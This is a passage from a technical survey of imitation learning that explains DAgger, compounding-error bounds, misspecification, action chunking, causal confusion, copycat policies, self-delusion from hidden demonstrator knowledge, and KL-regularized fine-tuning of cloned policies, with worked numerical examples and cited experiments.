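The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the demonstrator's actions in the states the learner reaches. After an ordinary first round of demonstrations and cloning, it repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action to take in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.

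The demonstrator can also take control for some steps in later rounds, so that poor early policies don't fill the data with irrelevant states. But Ross and colleagues found that leaving the learner in full control after the first round often works best.

Their bound depends on how much damage a single mistake can do. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine runs in which the learner controls the first few steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Each time we give the learner one more step, the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Once the learner controls all T steps, the total is

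extra cost ≤ uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. This is why DAgger collects data there.

The bound is linear in T only if the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes, a property called recoverability. If a walker strays onto the verge and needs two steps to get back, u is 2, and with an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps the total loss is at most 0.2. If the path runs along a cliff, one wrong step can ruin the whole run, so u is about 100 and the bound is 10 again.

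DAgger also needs a low ε. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies meets the bound to within a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. That error may be higher than a clone's error on the original demonstrations, because the policy must handle more kinds of state.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. However, the demonstrator has to be available throughout training. This was easy in the Mario test because the demonstrator was a planning program. In a driving task, a human demonstrator would have to keep choosing actions for a vehicle they weren't controlling.

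### When the length of the task hardly matters

The quadratic bound treats the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how well a clone performs after training on n recorded runs. Longer runs contain more decisions to learn from, so for a fixed n, this rate can fall as the task gets longer.

Because cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood for whole runs, standard results limit how far the learned distribution of runs can be from the true one. Suppose the learner chooses from N policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings,

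chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

The horizon T doesn't appear in the limit. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the limit is 3.7 per cent, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

A departure costs at most R, the range of a run's total reward, so the shortfall in expected return is at most

R · 2 ln(N/δ) / n

If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, then R = 1 and the shortfall doesn't depend on the task's length. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as in DAgger's bound. Foster and colleagues also proved that without further assumptions, such as recoverability, asking the demonstrator for corrections cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general.

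The policy must share its parameters across steps. If it used a separate set for each of 100 steps, with a million options per step, N would be a million to the power of 100. The limit in the example would then rise from 0.037 to 2.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is also weaker for demonstrators who act at random. In the same example, it allows a shortfall of up to 19 per cent of R, and halving that limit takes four times as many recordings.

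Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training clones on runs of different lengths in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For a given number of recorded runs, the clones' shortfall relative to the total reward available hardly depended on run length in either task.

### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

The log-loss result assumes that one of the candidate policies is the demonstrator's. Often none of them is, a problem statisticians call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that a robot may have a different body from the person it imitates, or different information about the situation.

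In a simple example, a demonstrator goes left or right at each of 100 steps. On 99 per cent of runs it goes right every time, and on the other 1 per cent it goes left every time. A clone trained to imitate the demonstrator has no memory, so it can learn only a single probability of going right. Log loss is lowest when that probability is 99 per cent, the demonstrator's overall share of right turns. The clone then goes left on 1 per cent of steps, so it mixes left and right turns in 63 per cent of its runs, which the demonstrator never does. Over ten steps, it would mix them in only 10 per cent of runs.

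Always going right would be a better policy, reproducing 99 per cent of the demonstrator's runs, but log loss rules it out because its loss on the leftward runs is infinite.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared the clone's distance from the demonstrator with that of the best policy in the learner's class. They used squared Hellinger distance, which is similar to KL divergence but always finite. The clone's distance can be larger by a factor proportional to T even when the probabilities are well behaved, and the factor can be infinite when they are not.

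Errors can grow in the same way under any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, whichever loss it uses, including the losses that methods like DAgger use. The recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth, because a method that compares whole runs can stay within a constant factor of the best policy. However, the known method requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth altogether for a simplified model of how language models choose tokens.

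Experiments with simulated robots support this. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained demonstrators with access to a simulator's exact state, then trained clones that saw only the last three frames. Those frames don't always reveal the full state, so the clones could not always tell what the demonstrator would do. Across tasks of 50 to 450 steps, the clones' shortfall, adjusted for reward scale and average prediction error, grew strongly with task length. DAgger's grew less, probably because the demonstrators could recover from mistakes.

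Song and colleagues contrast this with the Walker2d result and suggest that misspecification, more than a shortage of data, makes the errors grow. The two results come from separate papers with different set-ups, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only the clone's observations.

They also found that the best demonstrator to copy may not be the one trained for the task at hand. They trained demonstrators with different amounts of random noise in their movements, then used DAgger to copy each one in an environment with a moderate amount of noise. Some demonstrators trained with more noise than this produced better learners, much better for a walking humanoid and slightly better for a dog. This is likely because demonstrators trained with more noise act more similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the learner confuses those states. The advantage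 disappeared when the environment had no noise.

### Continuous actions

The bounds so far count a mistake whenever the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's. This works for words or moves in a board game, but not for continuous actions such as steering. If the clone turns the wheel 12.01 degrees when the demonstrator turns it 12, and is off by a similar amount at every step, its error rate is 100 per cent even though each error is tiny. A useful bound for such actions has to measure the size of the error, and it then depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies small differences.

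A clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for clones that are smooth and choose their actions from the current state alone. It constructs tasks that are stable both with no control and with the demonstrator in control, and in which the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. Adding the same amount of random noise to the clone in every state doesn't prevent the growth. At a growth rate of 10 per cent per step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would exceed a metre after 100 steps.

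### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof gives the learner two possible systems and too little data to tell which one it is in. We can see the idea in a simplified version with two coordinates, x and y, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The next values of x and y are

x′ = −0.5y + a₁

y′ = x + d · y + a₂

The value of d is 1.2 in system A and −1.2 in system B. With the actions set to zero, both systems are stable, and a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 30 per cent per step on average.

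In the recordings, y starts at zero and the demonstrator sets a₁ = 0.5x and a₂ = −x, so x halves at every step and y stays at zero. The recordings from A and B are identical because d has no effect while y is zero. If y became nonzero, the demonstrator in A would subtract 1.2y from a₂, and the one in B would add 1.2y.

Close to the recorded states, any smooth clone that copies the demonstrator accurately has

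a₂ = −x + q · y

for some number q, which the recordings don't determine. Substituting this into the second equation gives

y′ = (d + q) · y

An offset in y shrinks only if d + q is between −1 and 1. This requires q to be between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A and between 0.2 and 2.2 in system B, so no value works in both. The best compromise is q = 0, which makes an offset grow by 20 per cent per step in either system, or about 9,000-fold over 50 steps. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would copy the demonstrator poorly in the recorded states.

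Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty if it uses only the recordings. It might correctly infer a reward for keeping y at zero, but without knowing d it could not tell which correction would achieve that. Simchowitz and colleagues stress that their lower bound depends on the kind of policy the learner ends up with, regardless of how it trains. The learner can overcome the difficulty by practising in the environment. In the example, moving y away from zero once would reveal d.

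If the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in general, even with a more complicated policy. In a stable system, policies that change abruptly, use past observations or vary their randomness from state to state can avoid this growth in these tasks.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a hard but stable system. Cloning with squared error built up large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and predicting several actions at a time improved the diffusion policy further. A policy that set every action to zero made larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it eventually did better than all the learned policies. The demonstrator had only one way of doing the task, so the diffusion policy's advantage did not come from representing several strategies.

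### Action chunking and noisier demonstrations

Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out before observing again. Nearly all recent robot policies use it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without corrective feedback.

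The two-system example shows why. While a chunk is running, the clone doesn't react to y, so its reactions can't make an offset worse, and the system's own stability reduces the offset. Suppose the clone uses the earlier compromise and always plans as if there were no offset. The table shows what then happens to an offset of 1. The sizes are the same in systems A and B.

| Actions per chunk | Size of offset after one chunk | Size of offset after 40 steps |
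|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1,470 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.00000001 |

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a separate fast controller moves the arm towards them.

For systems that are unstable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some of the recordings. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the demonstrator corrects the deviation. In the example, the noise would move y away from zero, and the demonstrator's response would show whether to add or subtract 1.2y. Pomerleau called for such examples of recovery in 1988.

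With added noise, the demonstrator also doesn't have to correct the learner repeatedly. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, enough noise improved cloning about as much as methods that repeatedly query the demonstrator. On a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable than DAgger, which sometimes did worse because its early policies performed so poorly.

### Does chunking work by reducing compounding error?

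Chunking is also supposed to help because the policy makes fewer decisions, which effectively shortens the task. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions.

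The table gives success rates for some of the simulated tasks. The chunked and delayed columns show results for the best chunk length and the best delay, respectively. The last column shows results for a chunked policy that acts on an observation whose age is chosen at random at every step.

| Task | Ordinary clone | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
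| Libero-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Robomimic Can | 84% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Robomimic Square | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

On the Libero tasks, a delay helped about as much as chunking, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking works there. Lazzati and colleagues proved that in smooth, deterministic systems, a delayed policy has the same upper limit on compounding error as a chunked one. For a delay or chunk of k steps in a task of T steps, this limit grows in proportion to (k + 1)^(T/k), whereas an ordinary clone's error can grow as fast as 2^T. With 100 steps and a delay of ten, that is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰. Both figures are far too large to predict real performance, but they show the direction of the effect. A delayed policy benefits from acting on an older observation because the learner had made fewer errors when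 it was recorded.

The delayed policies did worse than chunked ones on Robomimic, especially at hanging a tool. Lazzati and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are usually more accurate than those of a typical member. In training, a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages, while a delayed policy learns from observations of only one age. Picking the observation's age at random recovers most of the lost performance, which supports this explanation.

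### Demonstrators who act on memory

Human demonstrators often act on things that the current camera image doesn't show. In one Libero task, people opening a drawer paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. Suppose a demonstrator always waits for ten steps and then moves. A clone whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it learns to wait with a probability of 10/11 at every step. It moves immediately on 9 per cent of runs and waits for at least 30 steps on 6 per cent. This is misspecification again, because no policy without memory can reproduce the pause. A policy can reproduce it by using an action chunk or delay at least as long as the pause.

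In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrators' reliance on memory is the main reason robots need to carry out long chunks of actions. Their policies received two frames and always predicted 15 actions, but carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from programs or trained policies that didn't rely on memory, carrying out one action at a time worked best. On a furniture assembly task, adding pauses and hidden plans to the demonstration program made longer chunks useful again.

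They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. If compounding error were the main reason long chunks worked better, this should have made short ones work better. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best policy carried out four actions at a time, as the compounding-error explanation predicts. But increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made little difference to the best chunk length. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections also made little difference, and no noticeable difference when the program used memory. The corrected policies missed fewer insertions but still repeated the same alignment movements without ever picking up the table leg.

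Giving the policy more memory had a larger effect. With human demonstrations and 16 to 20 frames of memory instead of two, the best policies made a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program that used memory, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a small bag, increasing the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions between observations from eight to two and improved the success rate, although each setting had only 20 trials.

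These results don't rule out compounding error as a cause. Zeng and colleagues tested the direct remedies on only one task, and they note that Zhang and colleagues found long chunks useful for hanging a tool even when the demonstrator had no memory. They suggest that the results conflict because Zhang and colleagues used relatively little data, and because their demonstrator failed about 30 per cent of the time, so keeping only its successes could have made the remaining behaviour appear to depend on the past. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little connection between how much the demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped. In several tasks, chunking helped considerably even though an ordinary clone predicted the demonstrator's actions almost as well.

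The two papers also differ on whether to give policies more memory. Lazzati and colleagues say that policies with access to the full history usually perform very poorly because they have to learn from many more possible inputs. Their Libero tasks had only 50 demonstrations each. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more, and on some tasks they processed recent and older frames with separate networks. With 200 demonstrations from the program that used memory, their long-memory policies still did worse when they took a new observation after fewer than four actions, but this problem shrank with 1,000 demonstrations. When demonstrations are scarce, a chunk or a delay may therefore still be the better choice, even though it makes the robot slower to react.

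## What wrong lessons can an imitator draw from demonstrations?

A policy with more inputs or a longer memory has more ways to predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong cues. It may then have low loss even on held-out demonstrations but fail when it acts on its own.

### The brake light

An imitator can mistake something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone mistakes this effect of braking for a cause and learns to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A second clone, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well.

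A clone can learn the wrong rule and still have a low training loss. Suppose that in 1,000 steps of driving, the driver brakes ten times, for ten steps each time, and the light shows whether the driver braked on the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after braking ends, so it predicts 98 per cent of the driver's actions. But a clone that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

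A clone that used only the light, and sampled its actions from the probabilities that minimise log loss, would start braking on about 1 per cent of steps, whether or not anyone was in the road. An entropy bonus would make it brake more often, but still not in response to pedestrians.

To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of clones on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The clones in each pair had identical networks and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The clones that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw it predicted held-out actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

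De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The collision counts varied widely between tests.

More data can help in cases like the brake light because the images still contain the true cause. The presence of a pedestrian predicts the driver's action at the few steps where the light does not, so with enough recordings of those steps, a clone that responds to the pedestrian gets a lower log loss than one that relies on the light.

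### Finding the cause by intervention

A faster remedy is to hide inputs and see what happens. The method that de Haan and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the demonstrator from any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random subset each time and telling the network which inputs are missing.
2. Test different subsets, either by running the resulting policies and recording their total reward, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the policies disagree most.
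3. Keep the subset that does best.

The 14 inputs of the simulated Hopper robot have 16,384 subsets, and the 30 used for Pong have about a billion. The method therefore assumes each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and estimates those amounts by regression. It then picks subsets to test using the exponential policy, with subsets in place of actions and estimated scores in place of rewards. Here entropy does help, because it keeps the search from settling on one subset too early.

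On both control tasks, the method found the true causes and came close to the unconfused clone's performance after tens of practice runs. GAIL also overcame the problem on Hopper, but needed about 1,500 runs. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the demonstrator took far fewer queries than DAgger on the control tasks, but didn't work on the Atari games.

The version that runs the policies needs a reward for each run, so it no longer learns from demonstrations alone. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate features of the world. Performance fell when de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each mixed several features.

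Later methods use other sources of information about causes. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies only the starting state, and needs no reward or further answers from the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer the clone's attention. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl is always beside the cup. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. A few demonstrations with the bowl somewhere else would help more than many with it in the usual place.

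Inferring a reward instead of copying actions doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a reward learned from people's comparisons of behaviour came to depend on irrelevant features, even with many comparisons.

### A correction that replaces what it should correct

A recent case of causal confusion involves robots already in use. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a small network learns to correct the robot's main model. The network's training target is the operator's action minus the action the main model proposed. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that giving the small network the proposed action as an input turns the problem into cloning the operator from scratch.

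Suppose the main model proposes a movement of 10 millimetres and the operator makes one of 12, so the small network's target is a correction of 2. The small network can produce the 2 by predicting the operator's 12 and subtracting the 10 it received as input. Adding that correction to the proposal cancels the 10 and leaves only the small network's prediction. The small network therefore has to predict the whole action after training on a few takeovers, in the situations where a much larger model failed.

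Guo and colleagues address this by showing the small correction network only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the main model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a correction network that saw the full proposed action lowered the success rate to 40 per cent, while adding one that didn't see the full action raised it to 95 per cent.

Guo and colleagues point out that more takeovers wouldn't stop the cancellation, but they would make the small network a better clone, so the harm should shrink. The proof also assumes a network that can represent any function. The evidence that the shortcut does damage in practice therefore comes from the test, which covered one task with few trials.

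### Copying the previous action

A clone can often infer what the demonstrator just did from two successive camera frames, even without a brake light to show it. Because people and robots tend to continue what they are doing, the previous action is a good guess at the next one, and the clone can learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem.

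They trained clones of six simulated robots on joint positions without velocities, so that a single frame lacked information the policy needed. They then tested how well a separate network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clone was more predictable than the demonstrator in every case, with a prediction error about eight times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on the humanoid. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move because they kept repeating the action of standing still.

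Wen and colleagues' solution adds an adversary to the training. One part of the clone's network summarises the two frames, and another chooses an action from the summary. They train the adversary to predict the previous action from the summary, and train the first part of the network to make that prediction fail. The previous and current actions have a lot in common, so removing everything about the previous one would also remove information the clone needs. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the training doesn't push the network to remove what the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

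| Average reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one frame | 1,300 | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Clone, two frames | 1,750 | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two frames with Wen and colleagues' method | 2,150 | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger with 1,000 queries | 2,240 | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Demonstrator | 2,348 | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

On Hopper, a version with the adversary but not the information penalty earned more than twice the reward of the ordinary two-frame clone, even though its error in predicting held-out actions was more than ten times as large. Selecting the policy with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant selecting the worse one.

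The adversary's objective is to maximise the entropy of the previous action given the summary and the current action. An entropy bonus on the policy itself would only add noise to the copied actions. More recordings of the same kind may not help either, because copying predicts new recordings almost as well as old ones. Interaction helped most on Walker, where DAgger came close to the demonstrator. Wen and colleagues' method needs no interaction, but they report that its gains weren't yet significant when the policy learned from images.

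### When the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't

The recordings so far have contained the reason for each action, even if the clone overlooked it, but some recordings leave it out. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the demonstrator, who knows which is which, always opens the one with the prize. If the recordings don't show what the demonstrator knew, the choices look random, and the best a clone can do is open each box half the time.

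In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a further error, which they call self-delusion. In the recordings, whichever box the demonstrator opens contains the prize. A model trained to predict the whole sequence will therefore choose a box at random, treat that guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer, and predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

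In longer tasks, the delusion affects later actions. Another of Ortega and colleagues' examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The demonstrator knows which is best, and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A learner starts with no idea, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, the weights are

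machine 3 is best: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

any other given machine is best: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

There are four other machines, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20 per cent to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 33 per cent, even though the machine paid nothing. The correct calculation leaves out the first factor in each line, because the learner's choice was a guess and so is no evidence of which machine is best. It gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 8 per cent.

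| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability it is best, counting own choices | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

A sequence model trained perfectly on unlimited recordings would act on the middle column. That column is right for predicting the demonstrator, who would be unlikely to play machine 3 five times in a row unless it was the best. In Ortega and colleagues' sample runs of 20 plays, two of the three learners that counted their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. All three learners that did not count their own choices were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

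Engineers had already seen self-driving cars repeat their early choices in this way, and *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls the habit latching. The paper studies a similar five-choice problem in which the learner receives unreliable feedback on whether its choice was correct. For some settings, a learner that counted its own choices as the demonstrator's succeeded in only one run out of five after 2,000 steps, no better than chance. A small change in the demonstrator's error rate or the reliability of the feedback could switch the learner between matching the demonstrator and latching.

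The slot machines have such a threshold too. Suppose a learner is almost certain that a wrong machine is best, and chooses as the demonstrator would if it were. If the demonstrator plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time, the learner tends to become more certain of its mistake, because each repeated choice affects its belief more than the feedback does. If the demonstrator plays the best machine only 40 per cent of the time, the feedback outweighs the repeated choices on average and the error fades. The entropy bonus discussed earlier, with λ = 1, would make the first learner repeat its favourite 38 per cent of the time instead of 60, but that still wouldn't be enough to correct the error. A much larger bonus would correct it, but the learner would then play almost at random.

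### When interaction cures the delusion

Ortega and colleagues note that more recordings don't remove the bias, even if they cover every possible sequence, because the hidden fact influenced the demonstrator's actions in all of them. The exception is a task whose observations soon reveal the hidden fact, since the learner then infers little from its own choices.

Interaction can help because it gives the learner no reason to treat its own past choices as evidence about the hidden fact. In DAgger, the demonstrator's answers depend on which machine is best, not on which one the learner tried. Swamy and colleagues proved that methods like DAgger can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance under two main conditions. The learner must be able to work out the hidden fact from what it observes, and its early mistakes must be recoverable. The result also covers methods that match rewards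 by practising in the environment, including GAIL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Their experiments with simulated robots fit the theory. In one, a running robot had to reach a target speed. The demonstrator knew the target, but the learner saw only whether the robot was above or below it. Giving the learner five steps of history made cloning worse on average, but didn't cause a sharp decline with DAgger.

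Even with interaction, a learner can't copy what the demonstrator never needs to do. Suppose the player with the two boxes could pay a small fee to look inside one. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is would never pay it, so neither the recordings nor later advice would teach the learner to look. Song and colleagues cite this failure to gather information as a known weakness of imitating a better-informed demonstrator. In their theoretical model, imitation can compete with reinforcement learning if the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that no amount of training removes. In their simulations, imitation also became less competitive as they added noise to the robots' movements.

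Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, whose earlier output becomes part of the text they continue. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot makes up an answer about a restaurant's menu and then treats that answer as evidence of what the restaurant serves.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Even a clone that avoids all these errors will copy the demonstrator's own mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator makes ten separate choices in each run and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. The demonstrator then makes one mistake per run on average, and so does a perfect clone. More recordings would only make the estimate of this 10 per cent error rate more precise, and an entropy bonus with λ = 1 would raise the clone's error rate to 25 per cent.

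Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrator's mistakes as noise in the pursuit of a goal. At temperature 1, the 90/10 split between right and wrong actions implies that the right action is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the wrong one. A learner trained on that reward at half the temperature chooses correctly 98.8 per cent of the time and makes about one mistake every eight runs. At temperature zero, it makes none. The improvement therefore comes from reducing entropy after inferring the reward.

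A clone can get the same benefit by always taking its most likely action, if the right action is the most common one in every state. When recordings are scarce, an inferred reward can do better, as in the earlier helicopter test, because correct choices in other states can outweigh a mistake in a state recorded only once.

Lowering the temperature reduces a demonstrator's mistakes only if they are random and the demonstrator usually prefers the better action. Consider a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is slow and avoids it on 95 trips out of 100, although it would save five minutes. Fitting a soft-optimal model at temperature 1 gives avoiding the bridge a reward 2.9 higher than crossing it. Halving the temperature then makes the learner avoid the bridge on 99.7 per cent of trips, so the systematic mistake becomes more common. If travel time were the only feature, the fitted model would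 assign higher rewards to longer trips. Asking the same driver for more advice wouldn't help, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whether avoiding the bridge is a mistake or a preference.

Someone who knows which parts of the behaviour matter can correct a systematic flaw in the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues noticed that operators who took over the robot moved slowly while making fine adjustments, and that the correction network learned to move slowly too. They changed the training targets to keep the operator's path but use the main model's pace. In the thermal pad simulation, the success rate rose from 77.5 to 95 per cent, and average overlap with the target area rose from 47 to 80 per cent.

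When recordings come from several people, a clone with memory can also become more likely to make mistakes after its first one. Suppose half the recordings come from an expert who makes a mistake on 2 per cent of steps and half from a novice who makes one on 30 per cent, and the recordings are unlabelled. A clone without memory makes mistakes on 16 per cent of steps. A clone with memory reproduces both kinds of run. After one mistake, there is a 94 per cent chance that it is in a novice's run, so the chance of a mistake on the next step rises to 28 per cent. Labelling the recordings would fix this, because the designer could then ask for the expert's behaviour.

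Mistakes in the recordings can also be useful. In Swamy and colleagues' five-choice problem, cloning matched the demonstrator across a wider range of settings when the demonstrator made more errors. This is probably because the recordings then included more of the situations the learner would face, although an error-prone demonstrator is also easier to match.

### Copying the motion but missing the purpose

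A person who has watched someone fill a cup from a teapot can fill one from a tap. The movements are different, but the purpose is the same. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested whether robots can do this. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task in its own surroundings. There are four levels:

- **L0:** the objects and layout are the same as in the video.
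- **L1:** the objects are the same but in different places.
- **L2:** the objects look different or have a different shape, but are of the same kind.
- **L3:** an object with a different function has to serve the same purpose, such as a tap instead of a teapot.

The researchers trained nine models, in 15 versions, on up to 45 tasks with paired recordings of people and robots. On new tasks in simulation, without further training, the best version succeeded only 13 per cent of the time across all four levels. On real robots, the best of the four models tested succeeded 29 per cent of the time.

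The models were then fine-tuned on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often human judges rated the real robots' attempts as successful.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill, the best on L0 to L2 | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| Average of four models | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is finding a new way to achieve the same purpose. The real robots also did worst at L3 on tasks from their training set, but other results are less clear. On new tasks without fine-tuning, they did no worse at L3 than at L0. In simulation, L2 was hardest, partly because it also changed which arm the robot had to use, while the robot could often handle the L3 objects in a familiar way.

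Some models relied only partly on the video. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a video of an unrelated task, one model's success rate on familiar simulated tasks fell from 67 per cent to zero, while another's fell from 81 per cent to 30. The second model had apparently learned to recognise some tasks from the objects in front of it.

More data helped at every level on the real robots after fine-tuning. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 45 raised success from 23 to 36 per cent at L3 and from 34 to 48 per cent at L0, so the gap between them didn't close. More randomness would vary the robot's movements without showing which ones serve the purpose. A reward for a full cup would apply equally to a teapot and a tap. This is the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning, but none of the nine models infers a reward. Zhou and colleagues suggest explicit goal inference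 for future work.

Guo and colleagues' experiments with GPT-6 Astra suggest another approach. When an operator took over, the researchers told the model only where the robot was at the start and end of the takeover, not how it moved in between. After two or three such corrections, the model largely stopped making the same kind of mistake. On a simulated task of attaching a camera to a tripod, its success rate rose from zero to 50 per cent, although the test had only ten versions of the task. Guo and colleagues say the method can't yet teach fine movements that need continuous correction.

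## How can a cloned policy be improved by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can improve a cloned policy in two ways. If a reward is available, the clone can serve as a reference policy, and the learner maximises the reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the clone. Otherwise, the learner has to derive a reward from the demonstrations or from the clone itself, and practise until it scores well on that reward.

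### The clone as a reference policy

With a KL penalty for departing from the clone, the best policy is the clone reweighted by exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature, as for any reference policy. Suppose a clone takes the north road on 73 per cent of trips and the south road on the rest, but roadworks now make the south road's Q-value higher by 1. At temperature 1, the reweighted policy takes each road about half the time. At 0.5, it goes south on 73 per cent of trips, and at 0.1 it almost always does. The clone also gives the learner a competent start, which matters most when the only reward comes at the end of a task that a beginner would never finish by chance.

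The penalty can also prevent learning. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones that output a bell curve over continuous actions. If the clone's curve has mean μ₀ and width σ₀, and the learner's has mean μ and width σ, the KL divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

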